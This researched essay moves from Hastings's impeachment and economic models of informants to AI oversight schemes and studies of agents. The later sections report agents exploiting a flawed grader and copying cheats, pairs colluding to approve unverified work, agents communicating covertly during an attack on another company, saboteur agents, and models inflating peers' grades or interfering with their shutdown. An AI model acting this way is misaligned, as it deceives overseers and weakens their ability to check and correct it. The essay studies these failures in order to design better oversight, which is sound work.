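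The Commons refused to let Francis, Hastings's best-known enemy, help manage the prosecution, although he had already supplied information that shaped part of the case. Impey, who was facing impeachment himself, accused Francis, Clavering and Monson of misconduct. Clavering and Monson were dead, so Francis had to defend all three in a speech of February 1788, the *Answer of Philip Francis, Esq*. In May the Commons decided not to impeach Impey. In 1789 they censured Burke for telling the Lords that Hastings had murdered Nandakumar.

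The Lords began trying Hastings in February 1788 and acquitted him by large majorities in April 1795, twenty years after Nandakumar's letter. The verdict counts somewhat in his favour, since both sides had ample time to present their evidence. But it is little help in judging the bribery charges of 1775, because by then the main accuser and two of the three councillors who had supported him were long dead. The trial may have made later governors more careful, since even an acquitted governor could face seven years of legal bills. It came too late to protect anyone who had informed on Hastings while he was in power.

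## What formal models say about rewarding accusers

Nandakumar was hanged after accusing Hastings, while Agrippa received the territory of his rival Antipas after accusing him. Since the 1980s, economists have built mathematical models of how such rewards and dangers change what informants say. They specify what each person knows, wants and can do, then work out how each would behave if everyone pursued their own interests and expected the others to do the same.

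### Opposed parties with checkable evidence

In 1986 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts asked when a decision maker can rely on people who all want to sway the decision. In their model, people can withhold evidence but cannot forge it, so someone with ten receipts can show any number of them from none to ten.

Under this rule, even a single self-interested party may reveal everything. Suppose a governor has between zero and ten receipts for grain he has delivered, and more receipts always make him look better. A governor with all ten will show them. A governor with nine will then show all nine, because otherwise the overseer will assume he has fewer. The same reasoning applies to eight, seven and so on, until showing nothing amounts to admitting he has none. This works only if the overseer is suspicious, knows which way the governor wants to mislead him, and is sure the governor still has his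 receipts. If a fire might have destroyed them, a governor who shows nothing may be honest.

The overseer can be much less shrewd when the parties compete. Milgrom and Roberts show that even an overseer who naively accepts whatever people prove to him can reach the right decision, provided that for every wrong decision he might make, somebody prefers the right one and has the evidence for it. For example, the victim of a selective report can supply what it left out. This condition failed in Gansu because nearly every official who knew about the fraud had shared in it.

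The result also depends on forgery being very difficult. Vaccari (2023), who studies two equally informed advisers with conflicting interests, points out that people can often misreport with reasonable effort. The constable who planted hair on the monks of Xiaoshan, for example, fabricated his evidence with almost no effort.

### Two advisers who can prove nothing

Many informants cannot prove what they report. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study a decision maker who consults two experts, one after the other. Both experts know the truth, but neither can prove it, and lying carries no penalty.

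An invented example shows how little one biased expert can convey. A governor has stolen between 0 and 100 chests of silver, with every amount equally likely. His rival knows the amount and wants the ruler to believe it is ten chests higher. If the ruler trusted exact figures, the rival would add ten, so the ruler can't trust them. The rival can credibly convey only whether the amount is below or above 30, which leads the ruler to estimate 15 or 65. If the governor has stolen exactly 30 chests, the rival would like the ruler to believe 40, and both estimates are 25 away from that. He prefers the low estimate if the true amount is below 30 and the high one if it is above, so he has no reason to lie about which side it is on.

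A second rival who also wants the estimate ten chests too high would confirm the first one's exaggeration. Krishna and Morgan prove that consulting a second expert never helps when both are biased in the same direction, and always helps when their biases are opposed.

Suppose the second expert is the governor's friend, who wants the estimate to be ten chests too low. Everyone expects the ruler to accept the rival's figure unless the friend disputes it, and to subtract 25 if he does. The true amount is 50. If the rival says 50, the friend lets it stand, because 50 is closer than 25 to the 40 he wants. If the rival exaggerates slightly and says 60, the friend disputes it and the estimate falls to 35, which the rival likes less than 50. But if the rival says 85, the friend disputes that too, and the ruler settles on 60, which is the estimate the rival wanted.

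Krishna and Morgan show that this difficulty is general. When each expert speaks only once, they fail to reveal the whole truth in at least some cases. A longer debate, in which the first expert may answer the second, can make full revelation possible.

The model assumes the ruler knows which way each expert leans. The pharaoh often did not know this, since Shuwardata and Abdi-Heba were enemies in one letter and allies in another.

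### When a false accusation pays

Rewards and penalties change these calculations. Let G be what a false accuser gains if the overseer believes him, F what he loses if a check exposes him, and p the chance of a check. On average, lying brings him

(1 − p) × G − p × F

A false accusation is profitable on average until p, the share of accusations checked, reaches G/(G + F). If the gain G is 100 and the penalty F is 50, the overseer has to check at least two thirds of accusations to make lying unprofitable. If F is 400, checking one fifth is enough. An overseer with few inspectors can therefore still deter lying by setting a heavy penalty.

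That assumes every check finds the truth. If checks expose only 60% of lies and F is 50, a liar still gains on average, even when the overseer checks every accusation. Checks can also wrongly clear the guilty. Suppose they clear one guilty man in five, F is 400, and the overseer checks everything. An honest accuser gains 100 four times out of five and loses 400 the fifth time, so on average he gains nothing. If he also fears retaliation, he will stay silent.

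The overseer can withhold a bounty until a check confirms the charge. But the accuser's gain, G, also includes any benefit from his rival's fall, which he receives as soon as the overseer acts on the charge.

### The price of silence

Jean Tirole's 1986 model is about an employer, a worker and a supervisor who sometimes finds evidence of how productive the worker is. The supervisor can hide this evidence but cannot invent it, and the worker may pay him to hide it. Tirole found that no contract serves the employer better than one that leaves the worker and supervisor nothing to gain from such a deal. Such a contract pays the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the worker would pay to hide it. The employer can also reduce what the worker would gain from a bribe, for instance by making the worker's pay depend less on results.

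Tirole's model assumes that the supervisor and the worker keep their promises to each other, although no court would enforce them. Where secret payments are risky or hard to arrange, the employer can offer less. The supervisor in this model takes his bribe after he has found something. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add a second type of bribe, which the worker pays in advance so that the supervisor won't look. They find that the employer can ignore this second type if supervision is cheap and likely to turn up information.

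A culprit with several potential informants has to pay all of them, because a single report can ruin him. Suppose he holds 300 and each witness would earn 40 by reporting him. He can pay off seven witnesses for 280, but eight would cost 320. Suppose instead that each witness would also lose 30 if the fraud came out, because he had taken a share. Reporting is then worth 10 to each witness, and the culprit can pay off thirty. Witnesses in Gansu had taken shares too, which is one reason their silence cost so little.

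Leniency for the first person to confess raises the price of a witness's silence back to 40, because a witness who reports first no longer loses the 30. The price may even rise above 40, because a witness who keeps quiet can now lose the 30 if somebody else confesses. If he thinks there is an even chance of that, he loses 15 on average by keeping quiet, so he will want 55. The culprit can then afford to pay only five witnesses.

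Competition authorities use leniency in this way against firms that fix prices. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a cartel of European truck makers that the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. One member, MAN, had revealed the cartel and received full immunity, which saved it about €1.2 billion. Other members received smaller fines, depending on when and how much they cooperated.

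An overseer can also break collusion by offering a larger reward, but this raises G as well. The table treats the reward as a false accuser's only gain.

| Reward | Witnesses a culprit with 300 can buy | Accusations to check if F is 50 | Accusations to check if F is 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7 | 44% | 9% |
| 100 | 3 | 67% | 20% |
| 150 | 2 | 75% | 27% |

If the penalty is small, an overseer who raises the reward from 40 to 150 has to check three quarters of accusations instead of less than half. A large penalty keeps the number of checks manageable but also frightens honest accusers who may not be able to prove what they saw.

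### Threats and random inspections

A culprit can silence witnesses with threats instead of bribes. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models an official, a witness who sees whether he is corrupt, and an overseer who hears only from the witness. The official doesn't learn what the witness said, only whether the overseer acts against him. If the overseer does, the official can retaliate against the witness.

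In the paper's numerical example, the official gains 5 from corruption and loses 10 if the overseer intervenes by sending inspectors. The witness gains 4 from an inspection if she reported him and 1 if she kept quiet. The official loses 20 for each unit of harm he does to her.

If the overseer inspects after every complaint and at no other time, the arrival of inspectors proves that the witness complained. The official threatens to do her slightly more than 4 units of harm if inspectors come, so she says nothing and none come. He never has to carry out the threat, so he loses nothing by making it.

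With these numbers, the best policy in the model is to inspect after half of all complaints and about 5% of the time when there has been no complaint. Inspectors now sometimes arrive even though the witness has kept quiet, and the official has to punish her anyway because he can't tell whether she complained. To silence her, he must threaten about 4.3 units of harm. He loses 87 whenever he carries out the threat, plus 10 from the inspection itself. A 5% chance of losing 97 is an average loss of about 5, which cancels out his gain from corruption. If he lets her speak, he has a 50% chance of losing 10, which also averages 5 and cancels out the gain.

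Ignoring half the complaints lets the overseer protect the witness with fewer inspections. Her protection depends on the ratio between the inspection rates for accused and unaccused officials, which here is roughly ten to one. If the overseer acted on every complaint, it would have to inspect about 10% of unaccused officials to protect her equally well. Even if it ignored half, it would inspect about 50 out of every 1,000 honest officials.

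When the same model allows for different kinds of officials and witnesses, the number of complaints under a single policy is compatible with any amount of corruption. The overseer can learn more by raising inspection rates while keeping their ratio fixed, for example from 10% of complaints and 1% of cases where the witness stays silent to 50% and 5%. Because the ratio is the same, a witness changes her message only if the official changes his conduct. If the share of officials who draw complaints falls from 30% to 18%, at least 12% of all officials have stopped being corrupt. The overseer should therefore make it safe enough for people to complain before stepping up inspections.

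Random inspections have their own dangers. An honest official who suffers from them may decide he might as well be corrupt. They also give cover to malicious witnesses. And the overseer has to stick to the policy even when ignoring a particular complaint looks negligent. The published version of the study, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), keeps the main conclusion that an overseer who responds too readily to informants silences them.

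None of this protects an accuser whose name is already known, as Nandakumar's was. A public bounty creates the same problem by identifying the person who earned it.

### Paying AI agents to expose one another

Idowu and colleagues suggest that operators of AI agents set up a bounty pool. An agent that noticed others taking turns to win bids, for example, would flag the pattern and collect a bounty if a human or an automated overseer confirmed it. They also propose agents that only watch and have no stake in the task.

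A bounty can influence an AI agent through reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores a model's actions and adjusts the model to make high-scoring actions more likely. The formula for false accusations then gives the average score a false accusation earns, and if that score is positive, training will tend to encourage false accusations. The developer can set F as high as it likes and can often check accusations against complete logs, which no king could do. A bounty that an operator only mentions in an agent's instructions may have much less effect, because training may never have taught the model to pursue it.

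The overseer must be able to confirm the reported facts, at least in a sample of cases. An agent that cheats on a coding task by editing the test file leaves a record, but one that quietly does poor work may not. The main objection is that agents will learn to file false reports against competitors. Idowu and colleagues add that agents may base reports on probabilities or internal representations that are hard to verify, and that sorting through false reports could overwhelm the system. They also argue that even uncertain reports deter collusion by raising the risk of detection. This is a fair answer if the operator only wants deterrence, but an operator deciding which agent to shut down still has to find out which reports are true.

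Leniency would work in a similar way. The first agent to break away from a collusive pattern and hand over the relevant logs would escape the penalty, and later confessions would earn less. The operator must be able to confirm the collusion and work out which agents took part. Idowu and colleagues see several difficulties:

- Developers can copy, reset or slightly alter an agent, so the threat of future punishment may carry little weight.
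- Agents might take turns colluding and confessing in order to collect the rewards.
- Agents that have drifted into coordination during training may have no internal state that amounts to knowing about it, which would leave them nothing to confess.

A 2023 proposal by Banerjee, which Idowu and colleagues describe, avoids the last difficulty for programs that set prices. If one program cuts its price and the others cut theirs to punish it, the operator makes up the first program's lost revenue. In theory the operator never has to pay, because the guarantee makes the programs race to cut prices first, which restores competition at once. In effect, the proposal insures an informant against retaliation instead of paying for an accusation. It needs no confession, but only because everyone can see the prices.

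An overseer that can measure the harm directly may not need an accuser. In simulations by Chica and colleagues (2024), also described by Idowu and colleagues, pricing programs learned to collude, but a large enough penalty for charging more than the market average nearly eliminated the collusion.

### Scoring reports against other reports

Peer prediction is meant for cases where nobody can check whether a report is true. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 for uses such as product reviews. It rewards a reviewer according to how well their report predicts what another reviewer says about the same item.

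If a scheme rewarded only agreement, two AI monitors could get the maximum score by always reporting that nothing was wrong. Some later schemes therefore subtract the agreement expected between reports on unrelated cases. Suppose a fifth of all logs contain cheating, and two monitors are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently. If they report honestly, they agree on 82% of the logs they both review. Their reports on two different logs would agree about 62% of the time by chance, so they score about 20 points. Monitors that approve everything agree 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they score zero.

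But if both monitors flag every log with an even number of lines, they always agree when they review the same log and agree half the time when they review different ones. They therefore score 50 points, far more than honest monitors. Two copies of one model might do something like this without planning to, because they share irrelevant habits. So peer prediction doesn't need a correct answer for each case, but it does need monitors whose mistakes are independent. The usual remedy is to use different models and mix in some cases whose answers the overseer already knows. That helps, but if the overseer can produce enough of these cases, it could score the monitors on them directly.

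### Debate between models

*AI safety via debate*, a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training two copies of a model to argue for different answers in front of a human judge. The training process rewards the winner, so each copy has a reason to expose the other's false statements. The debate narrows to a single disputed point, so the judge can settle a question that would be too hard to answer directly. In an early experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debating programs chose which pixels to reveal.

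Debate puts two opposed experts before a judge and allows rebuttals, much as in Krishna and Morgan's model. The judge doesn't need to know the right answer in advance but must be able to check the final disputed point. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, the debaters had read a story that the judges had not. Human judges answered questions about it correctly 88% of the time with debate and 60% without.

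The main objection is that a dishonest debater can build an argument so long and tangled that its opponent knows something is wrong but cannot find the mistake. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a new format to address this, in which one model breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent, provided that small errors in these estimates do not change the conclusion too much. Another 2025 paper, by Marie Buhl and colleagues, sketched how a developer could use debate training to argue that an AI system is safe. Much of that argument depended on open research questions, including whether a model that does well in debates is honest and whether it would stay honest once in use.

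### Whether capable AI systems would collude

All these schemes assume that an AI agent will expose another if the reward is large enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, rejects this assumption for very capable systems. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that such systems could coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, and that a group of them would probably behave like a single agent. Each could then keep a bargain without the bribes and threats that human conspirators need, and a reward for breaking it would have little effect.

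Eric Drexler takes the opposite view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that developers can prevent collusion by using systems that differ in their design, training and knowledge, and by giving them limited tasks and little chance to communicate. Any system that did not join in could expose the rest, so a conspiracy would have to include all of them.

Evidence from simpler systems supports parts of both positions. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating or being programmed to collude. They also cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which language models colluded less when there were more of them and they ran on different algorithms. Neither study shows what much more capable systems would do. Some current models have protected other models without being rewarded for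 it.

Drexler's argument also depends on the agents differing from one another, and in many deployments they don't. The culprit with 300 could not afford eight witnesses because each had to be paid separately. Eight copies of one model tend to behave alike, so they may be closer to a single witness. Random inspections of agents that nobody has accused would still be useful, since they don't depend on any agent's willingness to report.

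## AI agents that reported cheating, and those that did not

People who offer AI agents bounties or leniency assume that an agent needs an incentive to report another. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published by six Google DeepMind researchers in September 2026, describes a case in which many agents reported others with no reward on offer. The researchers had set out to study how a large group of agents collaborates. Clark (2026) summarises the paper in *Import AI 472*, as does The Next Web in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

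### A hundred agents and a flawed grader

The researchers gave 71 mathematical conjectures, some simple and others still unsolved, to 100 agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They could post on a public board, message one another privately, and read a shared library, to which the system added every submission that passed an automatic grader. They also had a private channel for reporting bugs or grievances. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that any agent that tried to bypass the grader would get no credit.

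The run started at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta found a flaw in the grader that let worthless proofs through. Other agents found these proofs in the library and copied the method. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

The researchers classed 9% of the agents as exploiters, who ignored the ban on cheating, and 5% as converts, who held back at first and then cheated. Another 24% were whistleblowers, who refused to cheat and protested. The other 62% never noticed the flaw and kept working on real proofs until they ran out of problems. So 24 of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw objected. That is an impressive share, but it includes agents that boycotted the task or posted in public, so fewer may have complained to the organisers.

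Some whistleblowers went to a lot of trouble. Prover-beta went through the library, worked out what had happened and told three other agents that they had been "swindled". It filed reports demanding disqualifications and stopped proving theorems in protest. Prover-rho wrote a test file to confirm the flaw but didn't cheat. It then posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Prover-phi asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheaters and reopen the problems. Several agents, including two that had cheated, suggested repairs to the grader.

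The whistleblowers had something to gain, because each problem went permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted proof, and disqualifying a cheat might have given the others another chance at it. But the organisers didn't need to trust them, since the false proofs were in the library and anyone could repeat prover-rho's test. A better reason for caution is that prover-phi suspected the problems were there to test the agents' alignment. The Next Web reported that nobody had planned such a test, but an agent that thinks it is being watched may behave better.

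### Why the complaints changed nothing

The complaints, like many of Rib-Hadda's letters to the pharaoh, went unanswered. Nobody monitored the private channel during the run, and the researchers read the messages only afterwards. The whistleblowers also had no way to dispute an accepted proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that had submitted it.

This inaction also encouraged more cheating. One agent that turned to cheating had seen others' false proofs go through without consequences, and decided that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Others gave up on honest work because cheats kept taking their problems. A human who checked the complaints once an hour might have missed the whole episode, so a useful reporting channel would probably have needed an automatic response, such as pausing the grader when several agents reported the same flaw.

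The researchers argue that repairing graders is not enough, because agents can find flaws faster than people can fix them. They draw on Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources, and treat the library as one. They recommend a way to resolve disputes, penalties that increase with the seriousness of the offence, and a role for the agents in making the rules. They also want agents to communicate through open channels that humans and other agents can audit. The cheat spread through the library, but prover-beta also found the evidence there, and cutting the agents off from one another would have removed that evidence too.

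If agents can penalise one another and a successful complaint reopens a problem, an agent can gain by disputing a rival's honest proof. A bounty of the kind Idowu and colleagues propose would increase that gain. Disputes would be fairly safe in mathematics, where a second, stricter check of the proof could settle them, but more dangerous in work that is harder to check.

The Next Web reports that the same behaviour appeared in independent runs, so it was not a single accident. The percentages may not hold for other groups of agents, since all 100 ran on one model.

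### Warnings before and after a cheat is accepted

Most of the DeepMind whistleblowers' warnings came after the grader had already accepted false proofs. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether this matters by running 17 experiments with 20,111 agent sessions, mostly using one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code that merely produced the expected answers. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test.

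When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, a shared record showed each agent what its teammates had submitted. When the record contained a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Vaid then added messages to the team's chat in which an honest agent named the faulty test and repeated the rule. The table gives the share of agents that cheated.

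| What the record showed | No warning | One warning | Two warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cheat among six teammates, without a label | 76% | 15% | 3% |
| A cheat without a label, in another experiment | 64% | 21% | Not tested |
| A cheat with the label "accepted" | 96% | 82% | Not tested |

In the first row, one warning prevented most of the copying, and a second prevented nearly all the rest. But once the system had accepted the cheat, four fifths of agents cheated despite the warning. When the cheat had no label, only 20% cheated after the same warning. (The 96% in the first row comes from a separate experiment with a similar record.)

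When an honest agent left a warning in the record above its own code, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 of 84 without the warning. A chat message from the cheater recommending its method made no difference.

Vaid's explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission, so a teammate's warning contradicts the system's apparent judgment. Adding a line to the record about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%, which supports this explanation. But permission can't fully explain the copying. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. The record had shown them a method that passed the test, regardless of the reviewer's decision. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might therefore help, but Vaid has not tested this.

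Warnings also helped in larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. After three rounds of spreading, 30% of the other agents were cheating when the planted honest agents kept quiet, compared with 12% when they posted warnings.

These results suggest that operators should run hidden tests before they accept a submission, and give honest agents time to object. Vaid recommends both, as well as a way for honest agents to get an acceptance reversed. But the experimenter arranged all the warnings, so the results don't show how often agents would warn one another on their own. The warnings were also all true, and an agent that obeys a true warning from a stranger might obey a false one just as readily. A malicious agent could then use false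 warnings to turn a team against sound work.

The choice of model may matter more than any warning. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat accepted. But Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Operators would need to test a model in their own setting before relying on it to report cheating.

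### Teams in which nobody checks

Agents can also fail to report wrongdoing because they never look for it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose which target to miss. Each team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model, and each coder wrote one part of the program.

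With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. Better models did not always make worse teams, however. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17.

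To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. A team got credit if any of its nine agents did these things, which gave it more chances than a single agent had. Even so, the Mythos Preview teams tested their programs and discovered harm less often than single agents did, and were less likely to fix the harm once they had discovered it. Some agents ignored the problem or explained it away, and others said it was somebody else's responsibility. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and have studied it in bystanders at emergencies since the 1960s.

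On average across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The gap fell to 4 points once the researchers allowed for differences in testing, discovering and fixing. This is good evidence that the teams' failure to check caused much of the gap, though it depends on an AI model having read the transcripts correctly. The link was weaker on the news task, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

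Several obvious remedies failed to close the gap on the sepsis task. Srinivasan and colleagues tried having coders review one another's work, giving each coder a dedicated reviewer, and having the manager review everything. They also tried all three arrangements with instructions to look for safety problems. In another version, coders had to report any safety concern they noticed to the manager, which was a limited duty to denounce. This didn't reliably help either, probably because a coder who has never run the finished program has nothing to report.

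The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change anyone's files, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before work began. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of single agents. On the news task, it worked for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind. An independent ethics lead had a similar effect when teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals.

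The safety lead could act on a problem, whereas the DeepMind whistleblowers could only complain about it. Having a safety lead also makes a team more dependent on one agent, which is risky if that agent is unreliable. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks they had designed to have incompatible goals.

### When two agents check each other

Two agents that approve each other's work may both gain by being lenient. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, gave pairs of agents a rule that they could approve a partner's work only after reading its complete log. The logs were too long for the channel between them, so the rule always required them to reject the work. But the reward usually favoured approval, and the pairs learned to approve each other's work anyway.

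After Cahyono told the agents that the rewards had stopped, both partners still approved unverified work in 56% of rounds with GPT-6-Luna, 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. In another version of the experiment, the rewards continued, but agents lost points for each improper approval and received an audit message naming the violation. Collusion fell from 83% to 19% of rounds with GPT-6-Luna, but only from 100% to 82% and 86% with the other two.

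Cahyono also replaced one member of each pair with a new agent that had no memory of the arrangement. The new agent always rejected its partner's work if the rewards had stopped. If they continued, it learned to approve the work, and the pair was colluding again within five rounds in 43 of 60 runs. Qing magistrates who took over a granary that was short of grain faced a similar temptation to settle with their predecessors instead of reporting them.

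Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion, as did making the channel large enough to carry the logs. The larger channel was more useful because it let the agents do their job, and they then approved deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The results show how long an improper habit can last, but rejecting a partner's work is a smaller step than reporting the partner to a human. Fortune reports that some models went beyond leniency and inflated a fellow model's performance review.

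### Silence in a real incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found an unauthorised way to communicate, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on another company. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They used an automated search of about 1,300 transcripts to look for agents that tried to alert a human or considered it. They found between three and six that considered it, and none that did it.

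The agents that considered reporting gave various reasons for staying silent. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no easy way to reach a human and did not look for one. Some took their concerns to the other agents, treating the group's message board as a reasonable authority to report to. One agent found a private key in some logs and asked the group for urgent containment. An AI model picked out these reasons from the transcripts, so they are tentative.

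Anderson, reviewing the incident for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, also found no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group. He suggests that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the most honest agents never saw what was happening, and those that did had already begun to misbehave. Similarly, most of the Gansu officials who knew about the false droughts had taken a share of the silver.

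This may explain much of the contrast with the DeepMind agents. Honest agents there could find the cheating during ordinary work, because the false proofs were in the library they used every day. They also had a channel they believed led to the organisers. But the two groups also ran on different models and had different tasks, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

A visible reporting channel would have been easy to provide, but it might not have produced many reports. Even if it had persuaded all six of the agents that may have considered alerting someone, fewer than one in 200 agents would have done so. But a single true report could have been enough to expose the attack if somebody had read it in time. Without a visible channel, the lack of complaints gave OpenAI no reason to think its agents were behaving well.

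### How often agents accuse the innocent

None of these studies measures how often an AI agent accuses an innocent colleague. Without that figure, an operator can't calculate how likely an accusation is to be true.

The closest experiment is in *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, where six agents running on an OpenAI coding model analysed random networks for a scientific report. One agent coordinated the work and another audited it. In six runs, one of the six agents was a saboteur, with secret instructions that presented five ways of distorting the results as strict scientific standards. A saboteur that trusted these instructions would believe that it was right and its colleagues were wrong.

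When the other agents detected the distortions, they objected, but the outcome depended on the saboteur's job. When the saboteur was the analyst, it responded to the auditor's objection by documenting its change, and the auditor approved the work. When it produced some of the data, it refused repeated orders to correct them, and the team left its results out. In another run, the saboteur and the coordinator wrote competing programs to overwrite each other's work. The saboteur did the most damage as the auditor, because it could change everyone else's code while claiming to check it. The corrupted data were still in place at the end of that run.

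An operator who only counted complaints would have struggled to tell who was at fault in these disputes, since both sides said they were enforcing proper standards. Recalculating a few results from the original data would have been much more informative. Five runs had no saboteur and could have shown how often the auditor accused an innocent agent, but the write-up gives no count. Any such count would have been rough anyway, with only eleven runs and one model.

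There is some evidence that models report harmless conduct. In 2025 Anthropic tested how models behaved when they came across apparent misconduct inside fictional organisations. The Decoder reports that they sometimes tried to expose conduct that the scenario described as harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean. The researchers thought the models were responding to the familiar pattern of a story about wrongdoing instead of judging the harm. It is unclear from this how often the models did so, and Anthropic called the wider evaluation, which covered 111 scenarios, "very provisional".

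Other tests measure how readily a model reports wrongdoing rather than how accurately. SnitchBench tests whether a model contacts the authorities or the press. Willison reproduces part of its scoring instructions, which exclude emails to a company's own legal or compliance department, so a model that told only the right person inside the company would count as silent. A high score shows that a model is willing to go outside the company, but does not show how it would treat a company that had done nothing wrong.

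Models also differ widely in the same situation. In a scenario from *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle at a substantial rate and DeepSeek v3.2 never did. In a case like this, an operator could be at least slightly reassured if Kimi reported nothing, but could infer nothing from DeepSeek's silence.

Vaid's experiments used an automatic detector to flag code that looked like a cheat, and AI readers who didn't know which condition the code came from then checked every flag. In the first experiment, only 78% of the flags were correct. After Vaid revised the detector, at least 99% were correct in the next six experiments. The detector was a simple program, not an agent with interests of its own, but its improvement shows the value of checking accusations and correcting the accuser.

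Claude's perfect record in the same study is harder to interpret. Claude reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, but every case had one, so an agent that complained about every test, sound or faulty, would have got the same score.

*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that developers could probably train models to investigate misconduct and report it when appropriate. Developers currently treat such reports as undesirable behaviour, and have not trained models to match the strength of a report to the strength of the evidence. Such training would need both guilty and innocent cases, including innocent cases that look suspicious at first.

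A false accusation can also do damage if the accused agent believes it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a test in which an agent does its work correctly, then receives a false complaint and can't reach the evidence that would refute it. The agent should leave the work alone and ask for that evidence, but it may instead accept the blame and "repair" something that was never broken. The test records both decisions, then runs a fixed series of later steps that succeed with the original work and fail if the agent has damaged it. An operator who asks an accused agent whether it did wrong may therefore get a false confession, as Qing interrogators did from their prisoners, even without threatening it.

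## AI agents that shielded one another

An AI agent that judges another may overlook an obvious fault. Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues studied this problem in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They tested GPT-5.2, two versions of Gemini 3, two Claude models and three models from Chinese companies. All eight sometimes protected another model from shutdown, although nobody had asked them to.

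### Inflated grades for peers facing shutdown

In each scenario, a "critic" model worked for a fictional company and learned about its past dealings with a second model, its peer. In four of the six scenarios, the critic had to grade the peer, and two of those tested only whether it would inflate the grade. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication published on the forum LessWrong, describes these two. In one, the critic reviewed a year of financial results and gave a grade from A to C. The results showed steady losses, so the honest grade under company guidelines was a C, which triggered shutdown. In the other, the critic marked 20 of the peer's answers, which the researchers had chosen so that an honest score would fall below the pass mark.

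According to Fortune, critics inflated scores to keep failing peers above the threshold. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as right. Neither the paper's abstract nor Fortune reports how often each model inflated scores. The rates of 97% and above that Fortune quotes are for other ways of protecting a peer, such as interfering with the shutdown.

The critic model read a record that rated its trust in the peer model at 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Critics protected even peers they had worked with badly, but they gave more protection to peers they trusted more.

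The replication covered five of the eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. It confirmed that critics favoured their peers and, in most scenarios, favoured trusted peers more. Its figures for inflated scores are differences from a baseline, so careless marking should not explain them. The size of the effect was less stable. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within ten percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter's team reran Gemini 3 Flash with an unchanged setup, their results also differed from those they had published. An operator therefore can't assume that a rate measured once will still hold after the provider updates a model.

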